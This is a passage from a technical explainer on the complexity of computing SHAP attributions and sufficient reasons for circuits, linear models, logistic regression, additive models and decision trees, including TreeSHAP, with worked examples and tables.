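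The proof starts with binary features and explains the input where every feature is 1, since we can relabel the values of a feature. Let feature 0 be the one we want to score, and let there be n others. Feature i is 1 with probability pᵢ. Write F₁ for the model with feature 0 set to 1, and F₀ for the model with it set to 0. While feature 0 is unknown, the model behaves like F₁ with probability p₀ and like F₀ otherwise. So adding feature 0 to a coalition S raises the average output by

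(1 − p₀) · ( E[F₁ | S] − E[F₀ | S] ),

where E[F₁ | S] is the average of F₁ when the features in S are known to be 1.

The Shapley weight depends only on the size of the coalition S. For G = F₁ and for G = F₀, we therefore need only the n + 1 totals V₀, V₁, …, Vₙ, rather than a separate value for each of the 2ⁿ coalitions. Here Vₖ is the sum of E[G | S] over all coalitions S of size k.

To find them, choose a number z > 0 and change every feature's probability of being 1 from pᵢ to

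(pᵢ + z) / (1 + z).

Let E_z[G] be the average of G under these shifted probabilities. The central step of the proof is the identity

V₀ + V₁z + V₂z² + … + Vₙzⁿ = (1 + z)ⁿ · E_z[G].

Van den Broeck and colleagues derive it by rearranging sums, but we can also see it from a random experiment. Put each feature in a coalition independently with probability z/(1 + z). Set the features in the coalition to 1 and draw the rest from their original distributions. The probability that feature i ends up as 1 is then

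z/(1 + z) + pᵢ/(1 + z) = (pᵢ + z)/(1 + z),

so the average output of the experiment is E_z[G]. We can calculate the same average by going through the coalitions. A particular coalition S of size k comes up with probability zᵏ/(1 + z)ⁿ, and the average output is then E[G | S]. Summing over all coalitions and multiplying by (1 + z)ⁿ gives the identity.

For each choice of z, a call to the algorithm returns the average E_z[G], which gives one linear equation for the unknown totals. Complexity theorists call an algorithm used this way an oracle. With n + 1 different values of z, we have n + 1 equations for n + 1 unknowns. They have exactly one solution, because the values of a polynomial of degree n at n + 1 points determine its coefficients.

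We can try this on x₁·x₂·x₃, using x₃ as feature 0. Then F₀ is always 0, F₁ = x₁·x₂ and n = 2.

| z | Shifted probability | E_z[F₁] | (1 + z)² · E_z[F₁] | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 9/16 | 9/4 | V₀ + V₁ + V₂ = 9/4 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 25/36 | 25/4 | V₀ + 2V₁ + 4V₂ = 25/4 |
| 3 | 7/8 | 49/64 | 49/4 | V₀ + 3V₁ + 9V₂ = 49/4 |

The solution is V₀ = 1/4, V₁ = 1 and V₂ = 1, which are the coefficients of (1/2 + z)². We recovered the polynomial from three averages, without using the fact that the model is a product. Applying the Shapley weights and the factor 1 − p₀ = 1/2 gives 7/24 again.

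Computing one feature's SHAP value takes n + 1 oracle calls for F₁ and n + 1 for F₀, plus time of order n³ to solve the equations. The same oracle handles both models, because setting p₀ to 1 or 0 turns F into F₁ or F₀. For features with more than two values, Van den Broeck and colleagues replace each feature with a binary one that records whether the original feature has the same value as in the input. They show that this leaves the SHAP values unchanged and that an oracle for the original model can still supply the averages.

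The argument depends on independence at two points. Knowing the features in the coalition must not change the distribution of the other features, and the shifted distribution must be fully factorised so that the oracle can handle it.

The theorem turns a question about attributions into one about averages, which researchers had already studied for many kinds of model. It explains why computing attributions is tractable for linear regression, decision trees, tree ensembles and factorisation machines. It also shows that the same task is #P-hard for naive Bayes classifiers, which compute the same kind of function as logistic regression. The theorem is less attractive as a practical algorithm because, although its equations have an exact solution in fractions, recovering coefficients from values can produce large errors with the rounded numbers that computers normally use. Mohammadi and colleagues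 found that related interpolation methods become unstable at around 50 features.

### Circuits that add and multiply

Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, give a more direct algorithm for models in the form of logical circuits. A circuit combines features through "and", "or" and "not" gates, and the output of one gate can feed into several others. Their algorithm works if the circuit has two properties:

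- It is deterministic if no two inputs of the same "or" gate can both be 1.
- It is decomposable if no two inputs of the same "and" gate depend on the same feature.

The conference classifier has both properties when we write it as "guidelines and (theory or (not theory and framework and applications))". The two sides of the "or" gate cannot both be 1, because one requires theory to be 1 and the other requires it to be 0. No feature appears on more than one side of an "and" gate.

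The algorithm moves from the features up to the output. For every gate and every k, it computes the gate's average output summed over all coalitions of k features below the gate. We can write each gate's sums as the coefficients of a polynomial, as we did for products. In the table, A(z) and B(z) are the polynomials of a gate's inputs.

| Gate | Polynomial | Why the step is valid |
|---|---|---|
| Feature with value e and probability p of being 1 | p + ez | The average is p if the feature is unknown and e if it is known. |
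| not A, with m features below | (1 + z)ᵐ − A(z) | The output is 1 minus the input, and (1 + z)ᵐ counts the coalitions of each size. |
| A or B | A(z) + B(z) | In a deterministic circuit at most one input is 1, so the output is their sum. |
| A and B | A(z) · B(z) | In a decomposable circuit the inputs share no features, so they are independent, and every coalition splits into a part for A and a part for B. |

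The rule for "or" needs adjusting if a feature occurs only below A. B(z) must then be multiplied by 1 + z, because the feature can be in or out of the coalition without affecting B.

To score a feature, the algorithm runs with that feature set to 1 and again with it set to 0. For the framework feature of the accepted paper, the polynomial for theory is 1/2, since its value is 0. The polynomial for "not theory" is (1 + z) − 1/2 = 1/2 + z. With framework set to 1, the output polynomial is

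(1/2 + z) · [ (1/2)(1 + z) + (1/2 + z)² ].

With framework set to 0, the squared term disappears, and the difference is (1/2 + z)³, or 1/8 + 3z/4 + 3z²/2 + z³. Weighting these four coefficients by the Shapley weights for four features, 1/4, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/4, gives a sum of 15/32. Multiplying by 1/2, the probability that framework is 0, gives 15/64, as before.

The running time for one feature is at most proportional to the number of connections in the circuit times the square of the number of features. The method also works for features with more than two values if the circuit's inputs are tests such as "colour = red". It covers decision trees and several kinds of decision diagram, which convert to deterministic and decomposable circuits in linear time. These circuits can be exponentially smaller than any equivalent decision tree.

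A circuit for the model that checks whether every pair of features matches avoids a long sum by adding within each pair before multiplying across pairs. For each pair, it computes "(x and y) or (not x and not y)". If the features are fair and both are 1 in the input, the polynomial for a pair is (1/2 + z)² + 1/4 = 1/2 + z + z². The "and" gates then multiply the polynomials for all the pairs. With 60 features, there are 30 polynomials to multiply, while writing the model as a sum of products would take over a billion terms.

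### What happens without these properties?

If a circuit is not deterministic, adding the averages of an "or" gate's inputs can count the same case twice. For two fair features, "x₁ or x₂" has an average of 3/4, but the averages of x₁ and x₂ sum to 1. If a circuit is not decomposable, multiplying the averages of an "and" gate's inputs can give the wrong result. For example, "x₁ and x₁" has an average of 1/2, but multiplying gives 1/4.

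Arenas and colleagues prove that computing SHAP values is #P-hard for circuits that have only one of the two properties, so the difficulty is not specific to one algorithm. For circuits that are decomposable but not deterministic, they use formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF), such as "(x₁ and x₂) or (x₂ and x₃)". Each bracket is a product of its variables, but both brackets can be true at once, so adding them does not always give the formula's value. Counting the satisfying assignments of DNF formulas is #P-hard, and that count can be recovered from the SHAP values.

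A formula that joins many short "or" clauses with "and" can be turned into a circuit that is deterministic but not decomposable. Rewriting "a or b" as "a or (not a and b)" makes every "or" gate deterministic without changing the formula's meaning. The clauses still share features, so the "and" gates that join them are not decomposable.

The equivalence between SHAP values and averages holds only for exact computation. A randomised algorithm from 1989 can estimate the number of satisfying assignments of any DNF formula to within any chosen percentage in polynomial time. Arenas and colleagues prove that, under widely believed assumptions, no such algorithm exists for the SHAP values of DNF formulas, even if every bracket contains at most two features, the formula has no "not", and all inputs are equally likely. A SHAP value is built from differences between averages, and subtracting two nearly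 equal estimates can leave mostly error. Arenas and colleagues also show that, for DNF formulas without "not", no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably determine which of two features has the higher score, again under standard assumptions.

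## Why are linear models the easiest case?

In a linear model, learning a feature's value changes the average output by the same amount no matter which other features are already known. The Shapley value is a weighted average of these changes, so it equals that amount and can be computed with one multiplication per feature instead of a sum over coalitions.

### The closed form

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, together with a constant b:

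F(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d.

With independent features, the value of a coalition is

v(S) = b + (sum of wᵢxᵢ over the features in S) + (sum of wᵢE[xᵢ] over the other features).

Adding feature j to S replaces wⱼE[xⱼ] with wⱼxⱼ and leaves all other terms alone. The increase is wⱼ(xⱼ − E[xⱼ]) for every S. Because the Shapley weights add up to 1, averaging over coalitions returns the same number:

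φⱼ = wⱼ(xⱼ − E[xⱼ]).

Van den Broeck and colleagues credit this closed form to Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who published it in 2014.

Suppose the weights are 3, −2 and 1, the constant is 0, and each feature is 0 or 1 with an average of 1/2. The input (1,0,1) has output 4, and the average output is 1. The SHAP values are 3 · 1/2 = 1.5, −2 · (−1/2) = 1 and 1 · 1/2 = 0.5, which sum to 4 − 1 = 3. The second feature has a negative weight but a positive score, because its value is below average. For the first feature, the four coalitions give:

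| Known before x₁ | v before | v after | Contribution of x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| x₂ | 2 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| x₃ | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 2.5 | 4 | 1.5 |

Computing all d scores takes d subtractions and d multiplications. The only data needed are the d feature averages, which can be computed in one pass over a dataset and reused for every later prediction. The formula holds under the interventional rule even when features are correlated, but it does not hold in general under the conditional rule, because known values shift the averages of the unknown ones. The formula also applies to an ensemble that averages several linear models, since the average is itself a linear model.

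Many other attribution methods compare a prediction with the output at a baseline, a chosen reference input x′. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) shows why such methods agree on linear models. It considers attributions with three properties: the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a feature that never affects the output scores 0, and the scores of a weighted sum of models are the weighted sum of their scores. A linear model is a sum of one-feature models. In the model for feature j, the other features score 0, so feature j must receive the whole difference, wⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ). This is the SHAP value when the baseline is the average input.

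The user can still choose any baseline. If it is (0,0,0), the scores in the example become 3, 0 and 1, so the second feature no longer gets any credit. Under a further continuity condition, Taimeskhanov and Garreau bound how far an attribution with the three properties can differ from a gradient-based version of the formula for smooth non-linear models. The bound falls to zero as the model becomes linear. Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that the usual requirements are too restrictive, and that methods satisfying them may share the known weaknesses of the gradient-based method.

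### Finding a smallest sufficient reason by sorting

A linear model becomes a classifier if it outputs "yes" whenever the weighted total reaches a threshold. This is the perceptron compared earlier with networks and trees. With a threshold of 2, the model above outputs "yes" for (1,0,1), whose total of 4 gives a surplus of 2 over the threshold.

A feature's swing is the largest amount by which changing it can lower the total. Changing x₁ from 1 to 0 lowers the total by 3, changing x₂ from 0 to 1 lowers it by 2, and changing x₃ from 1 to 0 lowers it by 1. A feature already at its least favourable value has a swing of 0. A set of features is a sufficient reason exactly when the swings of the features outside it add up to no more than the surplus. Fixing x₁ alone is not sufficient, because changing both x₂ and x₃ lowers the total by 3, to 1. Fixing x₁ and x₂ is sufficient, because changing x₃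 lowers the total only to 3.

Sorting the features by swing and fixing them from the largest down until the set suffices gives a smallest reason. An exchange argument proves this. If some smallest reason omits the feature with the largest swing, we can replace any member of the reason with that feature. The features left free then have no more combined swing than before, so the new set also suffices and has the same size. Repeating the exchange leads to the set that sorting finds.

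Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020) give this proof in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* and note that the problem resembles the knapsack problem, where items differ in size and value. The knapsack problem is NP-hard in general, but here every feature has the same size, so sorting the features solves it in time of order d·log d. Barceló and colleagues independently used the same ranking for perceptrons in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. The ranking also answers their minimum-change query, because changing the features with the largest swings first flips the prediction in the fewest changes. In the example, changing x₁ is enough, since the total drops to 1.

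Swings and SHAP values can rank features differently. In the example, each swing is twice the SHAP value only because every feature has an average of 1/2. If x₁ were 1 for 90 per cent of inputs, its SHAP value would fall to 3 · 0.1 = 0.3, the lowest of the three. Its swing would still be 3, and every sufficient reason would still contain it, because a sufficient reason must hold for all possible inputs, however rare, while a SHAP value measures a departure from the average.

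Naive Bayes classifiers also fit this scheme. They multiply the probabilities of the feature values within each class and pick the class with the larger product, and taking logarithms turns the products into sums. Marques-Silva and colleagues give the example of a classifier that predicts whether a listener is young or older from their opinions of four radio stations. For a listener who likes the first and third stations but not the second and fourth, it predicts "young" with a surplus of 2.56. The swings are 6.43, 5.90, 0 and 2.49; the third is 0 because liking that station counts against "young". To guarantee the prediction, the fixed features need a combined swing of more than 14.82 − 2.56 = 12.26. The first two stations supply 12.33, so liking the first and not the second guarantees the prediction.

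For a real-valued feature, the swing is the absolute value of its weight times the distance from its current value to the less favourable end of its permitted range. The explanation can then state a bound, such as an income of at least the applicant's current income. But the result depends on the range. If the permitted values include an extreme that no applicant ever has, the swing is large and the feature may appear in the explanation for that reason alone.

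### Listing all the reasons

A prediction can have exponentially many subset-minimal sufficient reasons, so no algorithm can always list them all in polynomial time. A listing has polynomial delay if the wait before each new item is polynomial, however long the full list is. Marques-Silva and colleagues achieve this with a search that goes through the features in order of decreasing swing and decides for each whether to fix it or leave it free. Two rules control the search:

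- When the fixed features suffice, output them and go back. The set is subset-minimal, because it did not suffice before the last feature joined, and that feature has the smallest swing in the set. Removing any other member would leave even less.
- Enter a branch only if fixing all the remaining features would suffice. Every branch then leads to at least one reason, so the search wastes no time in dead ends.

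In the three-feature example, the swings sum to 6 and the surplus is 2, so the fixed features need a combined swing of at least 4. Fixing x₁ and x₂ gives 3 + 2 = 5, so they form the first reason. The search then frees x₂ and fixes x₃, which gives 3 + 1 = 4, so x₁ and x₃ form the second. Fixing x₂ and x₃ without x₁ gives only 3, so the search ends. After the initial sort, the time between finding one reason and the next grows at most linearly with the number of features.

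To test the method, Marques-Silva and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers on 37 public datasets and requested up to a million reasons for each of 94,174 predictions. Finding the reasons took 0.23 seconds per prediction on average, and never more than 12 seconds. An earlier method, which first compiles the classifier into a decision diagram, could compile only 9 of the 37 classifiers within two hours and 32 gigabytes of memory.

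With the cap of a million, the average prediction had about 29,000 reasons, far too many to read. The list is still useful for comparison because it shows how often each feature appears. On two datasets, Marques-Silva and colleagues compared the most frequent features with the top five SHAP features and with the rules found by Anchor, a heuristic tool that searches for conditions sufficient for a prediction. Both usually overlapped with the frequent features, but in more than 2,000 cases the Anchor rule contained none of them. The researchers suggest that such rules deserve less trust. But frequency is also only a heuristic, as they acknowledge, and a rule made of rarely used features can still be a valid reason.

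### When the output is a decision or a probability

The closed form applies to the weighted total. People often want to explain something computed from that total, such as a yes-or-no decision, and the SHAP values for that decision are #P-hard to compute.

The difficulty comes from counting completions, the only one of the four queries that is hard for perceptrons. Barceló and colleagues prove this by a reduction from counting knapsack solutions. Given whole numbers s₁, …, sₙ and a capacity k, the task is to count the subsets whose sum is at most k. A perceptron with weights −s₁, …, −sₙ and constant k reaches a threshold of 0 exactly when the chosen numbers sum to at most k, so its yes answers match the solutions one to one. As with networks, we could compute this count from the SHAP values of the decision.

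The numbers in this reduction need many digits. If the weights are small integers, dynamic programming gives the count quickly by going through the features one by one and recording how many combinations reach each possible total. With 100 binary features and integer weights between −1,000 and 1,000, there are at most 100,001 possible totals, so about ten million steps suffice. Such algorithms run in pseudo-polynomial time, which is polynomial in the size of the numbers rather than in their number of digits. Barceló and colleagues also note that an efficient deterministic algorithm can approximate a perceptron's count to within any chosen percentage. Under standard assumptions, neither kind of algorithm exists for all multilayer perceptrons.

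Logistic regression, which outputs a probability, raises the same problem. It passes a linear total z through the function

σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The total z is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of yes and the probability of no, called the log-odds. The closed form gives SHAP values for the log-odds, but computing them for the probability is #P-hard.

Van den Broeck and colleagues prove this, for equally likely inputs, by a reduction from number partitioning. Given whole numbers k₁, …, kₙ that sum to 2c, the task is to count the subsets that sum to exactly c, which is #P-hard. Each feature records whether a number is in the subset, and the weights give the log-odds

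z = m · (sum of the subset − c − 1/2)

for some large m. The sum is a whole number, so z is at most −m/2 if the sum is c or less, and at least m/2 otherwise. The probability is therefore close to 0 in the first case and close to 1 in the second.

Now pair each subset with its complement. If one sums to c, so does the other, and both probabilities are close to 0. Otherwise exactly one of the two sums exceeds c, and the probabilities add up to about 1. So each pair contributes about 1 to the total of all probabilities unless it is a solution, which gives

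number of solutions ≈ 2ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁺¹ · E[F].

For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, c is 3, and the solutions are {3} and {1, 2}. With m = 10, the average output E[F] is 0.3758, and 8 − 16 · 0.3758 is 1.99, which rounds to 2. For n numbers, m only has to grow in proportion to n for rounding to give the exact count, so the weights stay short enough to write down. By efficiency, we can compute E[F] from the SHAP values on the probability scale, and then the number of solutions from E[F].

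Subtracting the threshold of 2 from the total in the running example gives the log-odds of a logistic regression, whose probability is at least 1/2 exactly when the classifier answers yes. One set of weights then has three attributions for the input (1,0,1):

| Output explained | Output at the input | Average output | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Exact scores in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 2 | −1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | One multiplication each |
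| Probability | 0.881 | 0.354 | 0.278 | 0.172 | 0.077 | #P-hard |
| Decision (1 for yes) | 1 | 0.375 | 0.458 | 0.083 | 0.083 | #P-hard |

On the log-odds scale, x₂ scores twice as much as x₃, but the two score the same when the decision is attributed. Learning x₁ always adds 1.5 to the average log-odds, but it adds 0.24 to the average probability if nothing else is known and 0.31 if both other features are known. On the probability scale, the contribution therefore depends on the coalition, and the average over coalitions can no longer be skipped. A report of SHAP values for logistic regression has to state the scale, because the easily computed log-odds scores do not divide the probability among the features.

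The problem is hard on the probability scale partly because the weights can be precise. If the weights are multiples of a common unit and produce few distinct totals, the dynamic programme can count the combinations that give each total. The average probability is then the average of σ over the totals, weighted by those counts.

### Reasons that hold with high probability

A δ-sufficient reason can be far shorter than one with an absolute guarantee. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) describes a classifier with 1,000 binary features, a threshold of 1,250, a weight of 1,000 on the first feature and a weight of 1 on each of the others. If every feature is 1, the smallest sufficient reason has 251 features: the first and any 250 others. But if only the first feature is fixed and the rest are random, about 500 of the others will be 1 and the answer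 stays yes with probability above 0.999999, so the first feature is enough to explain the prediction for most purposes.

Finding the smallest δ-sufficient reason exactly is intractable for linear models under standard assumptions, since computing the probability that the prediction survives is the counting problem above. Subercaseaux and colleagues therefore relax the target. Someone who asks why a bank rejected an application, and wants an explanation that holds for 95 per cent of similar applicants, would hardly mind if it held for 94.9997 per cent. So they accept a smallest reason for any guarantee δ* between δ − ε and δ + ε. Their algorithm has four steps:

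1. Choose δ* at random from that interval.
2. Rank the features by how strongly their present values support the prediction.
3. Search for the smallest k such that fixing the top k features preserves the prediction with probability at least δ*, halving the range of candidates at each step.
4. Estimate each probability in the search from random samples.

Sampling cannot distinguish a probability just above the required level from one just below it. Choosing δ* at random makes it unlikely that a probability lies this close to the level. The running time is polynomial in the number of features, 1/ε and 1/γ, where γ is the permitted probability of failure.

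The ranking is valid because, when every free feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, fixing a feature with more support makes the answer at least as likely to stay the same as fixing one with less support. In the running example, the answer stays yes with probability 3/8 if no feature is fixed, 3/4 if x₁ is fixed, and 1 if x₁ and x₂ are fixed. So x₁ alone is a smallest reason for any guaranteed probability above 3/8 and up to 3/4.

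Computing the probabilities is only part of the problem. They are easy to compute for a decision tree, but no good ranking of the features is available. Kozachinskiy proved in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) that even approximating the size of a tree's smallest δ-sufficient reason is hard. Subercaseaux and colleagues describe linear models as the first class with an efficient algorithm for the relaxed problem.

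The result covers only binary features, and the ranking can fail when the features have different probabilities of being 1, because fixing a feature that nearly always takes its present value adds little to the guarantee, even if its weight is large. For some linear models with d features, raising the guarantee slightly, from δ to δ + ε, multiplies the size of the explanation by nearly √d, so the relaxed answer may be much longer than the one the user asked for. The method is also slow at present. With 500 features, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, its formula requires about 300 million samples at each step of the search.

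Subset-minimal reasons are easier to find. For most models, a δ-sufficient reason may stay δ-sufficient when several features are removed together, even though removing any one of them alone would make it insufficient. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that this cannot happen for linear models with independent binary features, whatever the features' probabilities. So removing features one at a time until no single feature can be removed yields a subset-minimal reason, provided that the probabilities are accurate enough.

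Earlier work was more practical. In *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022), Izza and co-authors compute short explanations for naive Bayes classifiers with a pseudo-polynomial method. On average, the explanations were shorter than the target size and more reliable than the required δ, and they recommend δ = 0.95 as a good compromise. According to Subercaseaux and colleagues, the earlier methods had no theoretical guarantee on explanation size.

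### Replacing each weight with a curve

A generalised additive model replaces each term wᵢxᵢ with a function of one feature:

F(x) = β₀ + β₁f₁(x₁) + … + β_d f_d(x_d).

The component functions f₁, …, f_d may be splines (smooth curves made of polynomial pieces), small neural networks or sets of boosted decision trees. Features still do not interact, so for independent features the closed form becomes

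φⱼ = βⱼ · ( fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ] ).

Sorting features by swing also works for additive models. A feature's swing is the distance from its current contribution to the least favourable value its component can produce. SHAP values for the total require the average of each component, and sufficient reasons require its minimum or maximum. How easy an additive model is to explain depends largely on how easy these numbers are to find.

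*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) determines when they are. It distinguishes features with a fixed list of possible values, features that can take any whole number in a large range, and continuous features. In the table, "regression" means explaining the total, "classification" means explaining the decision, and a feature is redundant if changing it never alters the decision.

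| Inputs | Components | Smallest sufficient reason | Smallest contrastive reason | SHAP, regression | SHAP, classification | Is a feature redundant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of values | Any | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial | #P-complete, but pseudo-polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Large discrete range | Splines | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial | #P-complete | coNP-complete |
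| Continuous | Splines | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial | #P-complete | Polynomial |
| Large range or continuous | Neural networks or boosted trees | coNP-hard | NP-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete | coNP-complete |

If a feature has only a few possible values, a computer can run the component on each of them and find the minimum, maximum and average, so the type of component hardly matters. For splines, calculus gives these three quantities over a whole interval. A neural network can be hard to analyse even with a single input, because a number with q binary digits can carry the values of q yes-or-no variables, which is enough to encode a difficult problem.

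For linear models, only SHAP is harder to compute for classification than for regression. A classifier such as a perceptron applies a threshold to the weighted sum, so the output is no longer linear and the features' contributions can no longer be computed separately. Sufficient and contrastive reasons are already defined by the decision, and the worst-case sum can be found by adding each feature's worst case, so the threshold makes them no harder to compute.

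Redundancy is the one query that continuous inputs can make easier. Suppose we add a fourth binary feature with weight 0.5 to the running example. The other three features always produce a whole-number total, so adding 0.5 never raises a total from below 2 to 2 or more, and the feature is redundant despite its weight. Proving redundancy in general requires showing that no combination of the other features gives a total just far enough below the threshold for the feature to make a difference, which is hard even for a linear classifier. With continuous inputs, the totals vary without gaps. Bassan and colleagues show that a feature is then redundant only if its component contributes nothing at any value, which is easy to check for splines.

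Making a neural network additive therefore helps most when each feature has few possible values. Finding the smallest sufficient reason then takes polynomial time instead of being Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and computing SHAP for regression takes polynomial time instead of being #P-complete. With a large range of values or continuous inputs, SHAP stays #P-complete, and the smallest sufficient reason is the only query in the table that becomes easier. An algorithm can find it in polynomial time if it can call a solver for NP problems. It uses the solver to find the extreme values of each component, then finds the smallest sufficient reason by sorting.

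Dividing continuous features into a limited number of bins and rounding the coefficients are common engineering steps that bring a model closer to the tractable cases. Many additive-model pipelines already bin features, and rounding makes the pseudo-polynomial algorithms for classification practical. Bassan and colleagues recommend both steps, and add that their polynomial algorithms run in time proportional to the size of the model. If someone bins or rounds a model after training, however, the explanation is exact only for the altered model.

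Many additive models in use also contain terms for pairs of features, which Bassan and colleagues leave to future work. SHAP for regression remains easy to compute with such terms if each feature takes few values, because linearity still separates the terms and each term's average runs over a small table. Sorting fails, however, because the least favourable value of one feature can depend on the value of another. With arbitrary pair terms, finding the worst combination is NP-hard, because it includes as a special case the problem of splitting a graph's vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible between them.

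## What makes decision trees tractable, and why does depth matter?

A decision tree's SHAP values are tractable when the features are independent, because every input ends at exactly one leaf. We can therefore write the tree as a sum with one product per leaf and compute the SHAP values of each product separately. The closed form for linear and additive models does not apply to a tree, because its features interact.

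### A tree as a sum over leaves

An input to a decision tree starts at the root and takes one branch at each test until it reaches a leaf, whose value is the output. For a given leaf, each test on the path has a factor that is 1 if the input takes the branch toward that leaf and 0 otherwise. The product of these factors is 1 for inputs that reach the leaf and 0 for all others. The tree's output is the sum, over all leaves, of each leaf's product times its value.

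Take a tree with two yes-or-no features. If x₁ = 0, the output is 0. If x₁ = 1, the tree tests x₂, and the output is 12 if x₂ = 1 and 4 if x₂ = 0. The leaf with value 0 drops out of the sum, which leaves

F = 12·x₁·x₂ + 4·x₁·(1 − x₂).

Suppose the features are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, and we want to explain the output at (1,1). The formula for a single product gives the scores for each leaf:

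| Leaf | Output at (1,1) | Average output | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12·x₁·x₂ | 12 | 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4·x₁·(1 − x₂) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Whole tree | 12 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Listing the coalitions gives the same result. The average output is 4 if we know neither feature, 8 if we know only x₁, 6 if we know only x₂, and 12 if we know both. So x₁ adds 4 if we learn it first and 6 if we learn it second, and x₂ adds 2 and 4 respectively.

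The input (1,1) does not reach the leaf with value 4, but that leaf still affects the scores. Until we know x₂, the input might reach it. Learning that x₂ = 1 rules this out, which lowers x₂'s score by 1.5 points.

Tests on real-valued features work the same way. If a path tests whether income is above 20,000 and whether it is at most 50,000, we merge the two tests into one factor that is 1 when income lies in that range. Each product then has one factor per distinct feature on the path, so the number of factors is at most the depth of the tree. Features that are not on the path score 0 for that leaf, and leaving them out of the calculation does not change the scores of the features on the path.

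### TreeSHAP step by step

Paths to different leaves share their upper tests, so a computer that handled each leaf from scratch would repeat much of its work. TreeSHAP, an algorithm by Lundberg and co-authors, avoids some of this by going through the tree once. As Sarpong and Commey describe it, the algorithm keeps a polynomial at each node and passes it down to the leaves. In the notation used for products, the steps are:

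1. Start at the root with the polynomial 1.
2. At a test, follow both branches. For each branch, multiply the polynomial by a bracket (m + az). Here m is the share of the training rows at this node that took the branch, and a is 1 if the input takes it and 0 if not.
3. If an earlier test on the path used the same feature, divide out its old bracket and insert a merged one, whose m and a are the products of the old and new values.
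4. At a leaf, go through the features on the path. For each one, divide out its bracket, weight the remaining coefficients with the Shapley weights, and multiply the result by (a − m) and by the value of the leaf. Add this to the feature's total.

In the example, the polynomial at the leaf with value 12 is (1/2 + z)². Dividing out one bracket leaves 1/2 + z. With two features, both Shapley weights are 1/2, so the weighted sum is 3/4 and the score is 12 · 1/2 · 3/4 = 4.5. At the leaf with value 4, the bracket for x₂ is 1/2 because the input takes the other branch, and x₂'s score there is 4 · (−1/2) · 3/4 = −1.5.

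Dividing out a bracket takes about D steps on a path with D features, and the algorithm does this for up to D features at each leaf. T trees with L leaves each therefore take on the order of T·L·D² steps. For 500 trees with 64 leaves each and depth 6, this is about 1.2 million steps per prediction, whether the dataset has 50 features or 50,000.

### The two roles of depth

Depth affects the amount of computation directly through D², because it limits how many features can interact in one product. It also affects the number of leaves, L, which can be as high as 2^D. The second effect is much larger, but only in bushy trees. By contrast, a tree that checks for 100 documents one after another and approves an application as soon as it finds one has depth 100 but only 101 leaves.

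| Tree | Depth | Leaves | L·D² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tree | 6 | 64 | 2,304 |
| Full tree | 10 | 1,024 | 102,400 |
| Full tree | 20 | 1,048,576 | about 419 million |
| Chain of 100 tests | 100 | 101 | 1,010,000 |

A tree with L leaves has depth at most L − 1, so L·D² is always less than L³. Every decision tree, even a deep one, is therefore tractable relative to its own size. A depth limit also bounds that size. A tree of depth 6 has at most 64 leaves and uses at most 63 features, however many the dataset has. Without such a limit, the tree can be enormous, as it must be to represent the parity of all features, and attribution is then slow even if the algorithm takes little time per leaf.

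### Path-dependent and interventional TreeSHAP

The steps above describe the path-dependent version of TreeSHAP, which handles an unknown feature by weighting each branch by the share of training rows that took it. It needs no data beyond the row counts for each branch, which tree software usually stores. The result matches both the interventional and the conditional SHAP values if the features are independent in the training data, but it can differ from both if they are correlated.

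Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models*, show that the path-dependent scores can even depend on how a tree arranges its tests. They construct two statistically similar trees that compute exactly the same function, yet on a sizeable part of the data the top-ranked feature differs. We can see the effect by rearranging the small tree so that it tests x₂ first and x₁ second, with the same outputs as before. Suppose that (0,0) and (1,1) each make up 3/8 of the training rows, and (0,1) and (1,0) each make up 1/8. The average output is now 5, and the scores at (1,1) are:

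| Method | Known: x₁ only | Known: x₂ only | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, x₁ tested first | 10 | 6 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Path-dependent, x₂ tested first | 8 | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Interventional, either tree | 8 | 6 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Conditional, either tree | 10 | 9 | 4 | 3 |

The two middle columns give the average output under each method. At the lower test, the training shares reflect the branch that the rows have already taken, so the path-dependent method behaves like the conditional rule. At the root, the rows have not yet taken a branch, so it behaves like the interventional rule. Swapping the tests therefore swaps how the two features are treated, which reverses their ranking. More data would not remove the discrepancy, since these are exact proportions. Filom and colleagues point out that lenders in the United States must tell declined applicants the main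 factors behind the decision. A lender that relied on path-dependent scores could name a different main factor after a change to the tree that leaves every prediction the same.

The interventional version of TreeSHAP takes its values for unknown features from the rows of a background dataset. For each row and each leaf, it compares the tests that the input passes with those that the row passes. Let p be the number of features on the path for which only the input passes, and q the number for which only the row passes. If both fail on some feature, no mixture of the two can reach the leaf, and the leaf contributes nothing. Otherwise a mixture reaches the leaf exactly when it takes the p features from the input and the q features from the row. The Shapley formula then has a closed form:

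- each of the p features gains (leaf value) · (p − 1)! · q! / (p + q)!
- each of the q features loses (leaf value) · p! · (q − 1)! / (p + q)!

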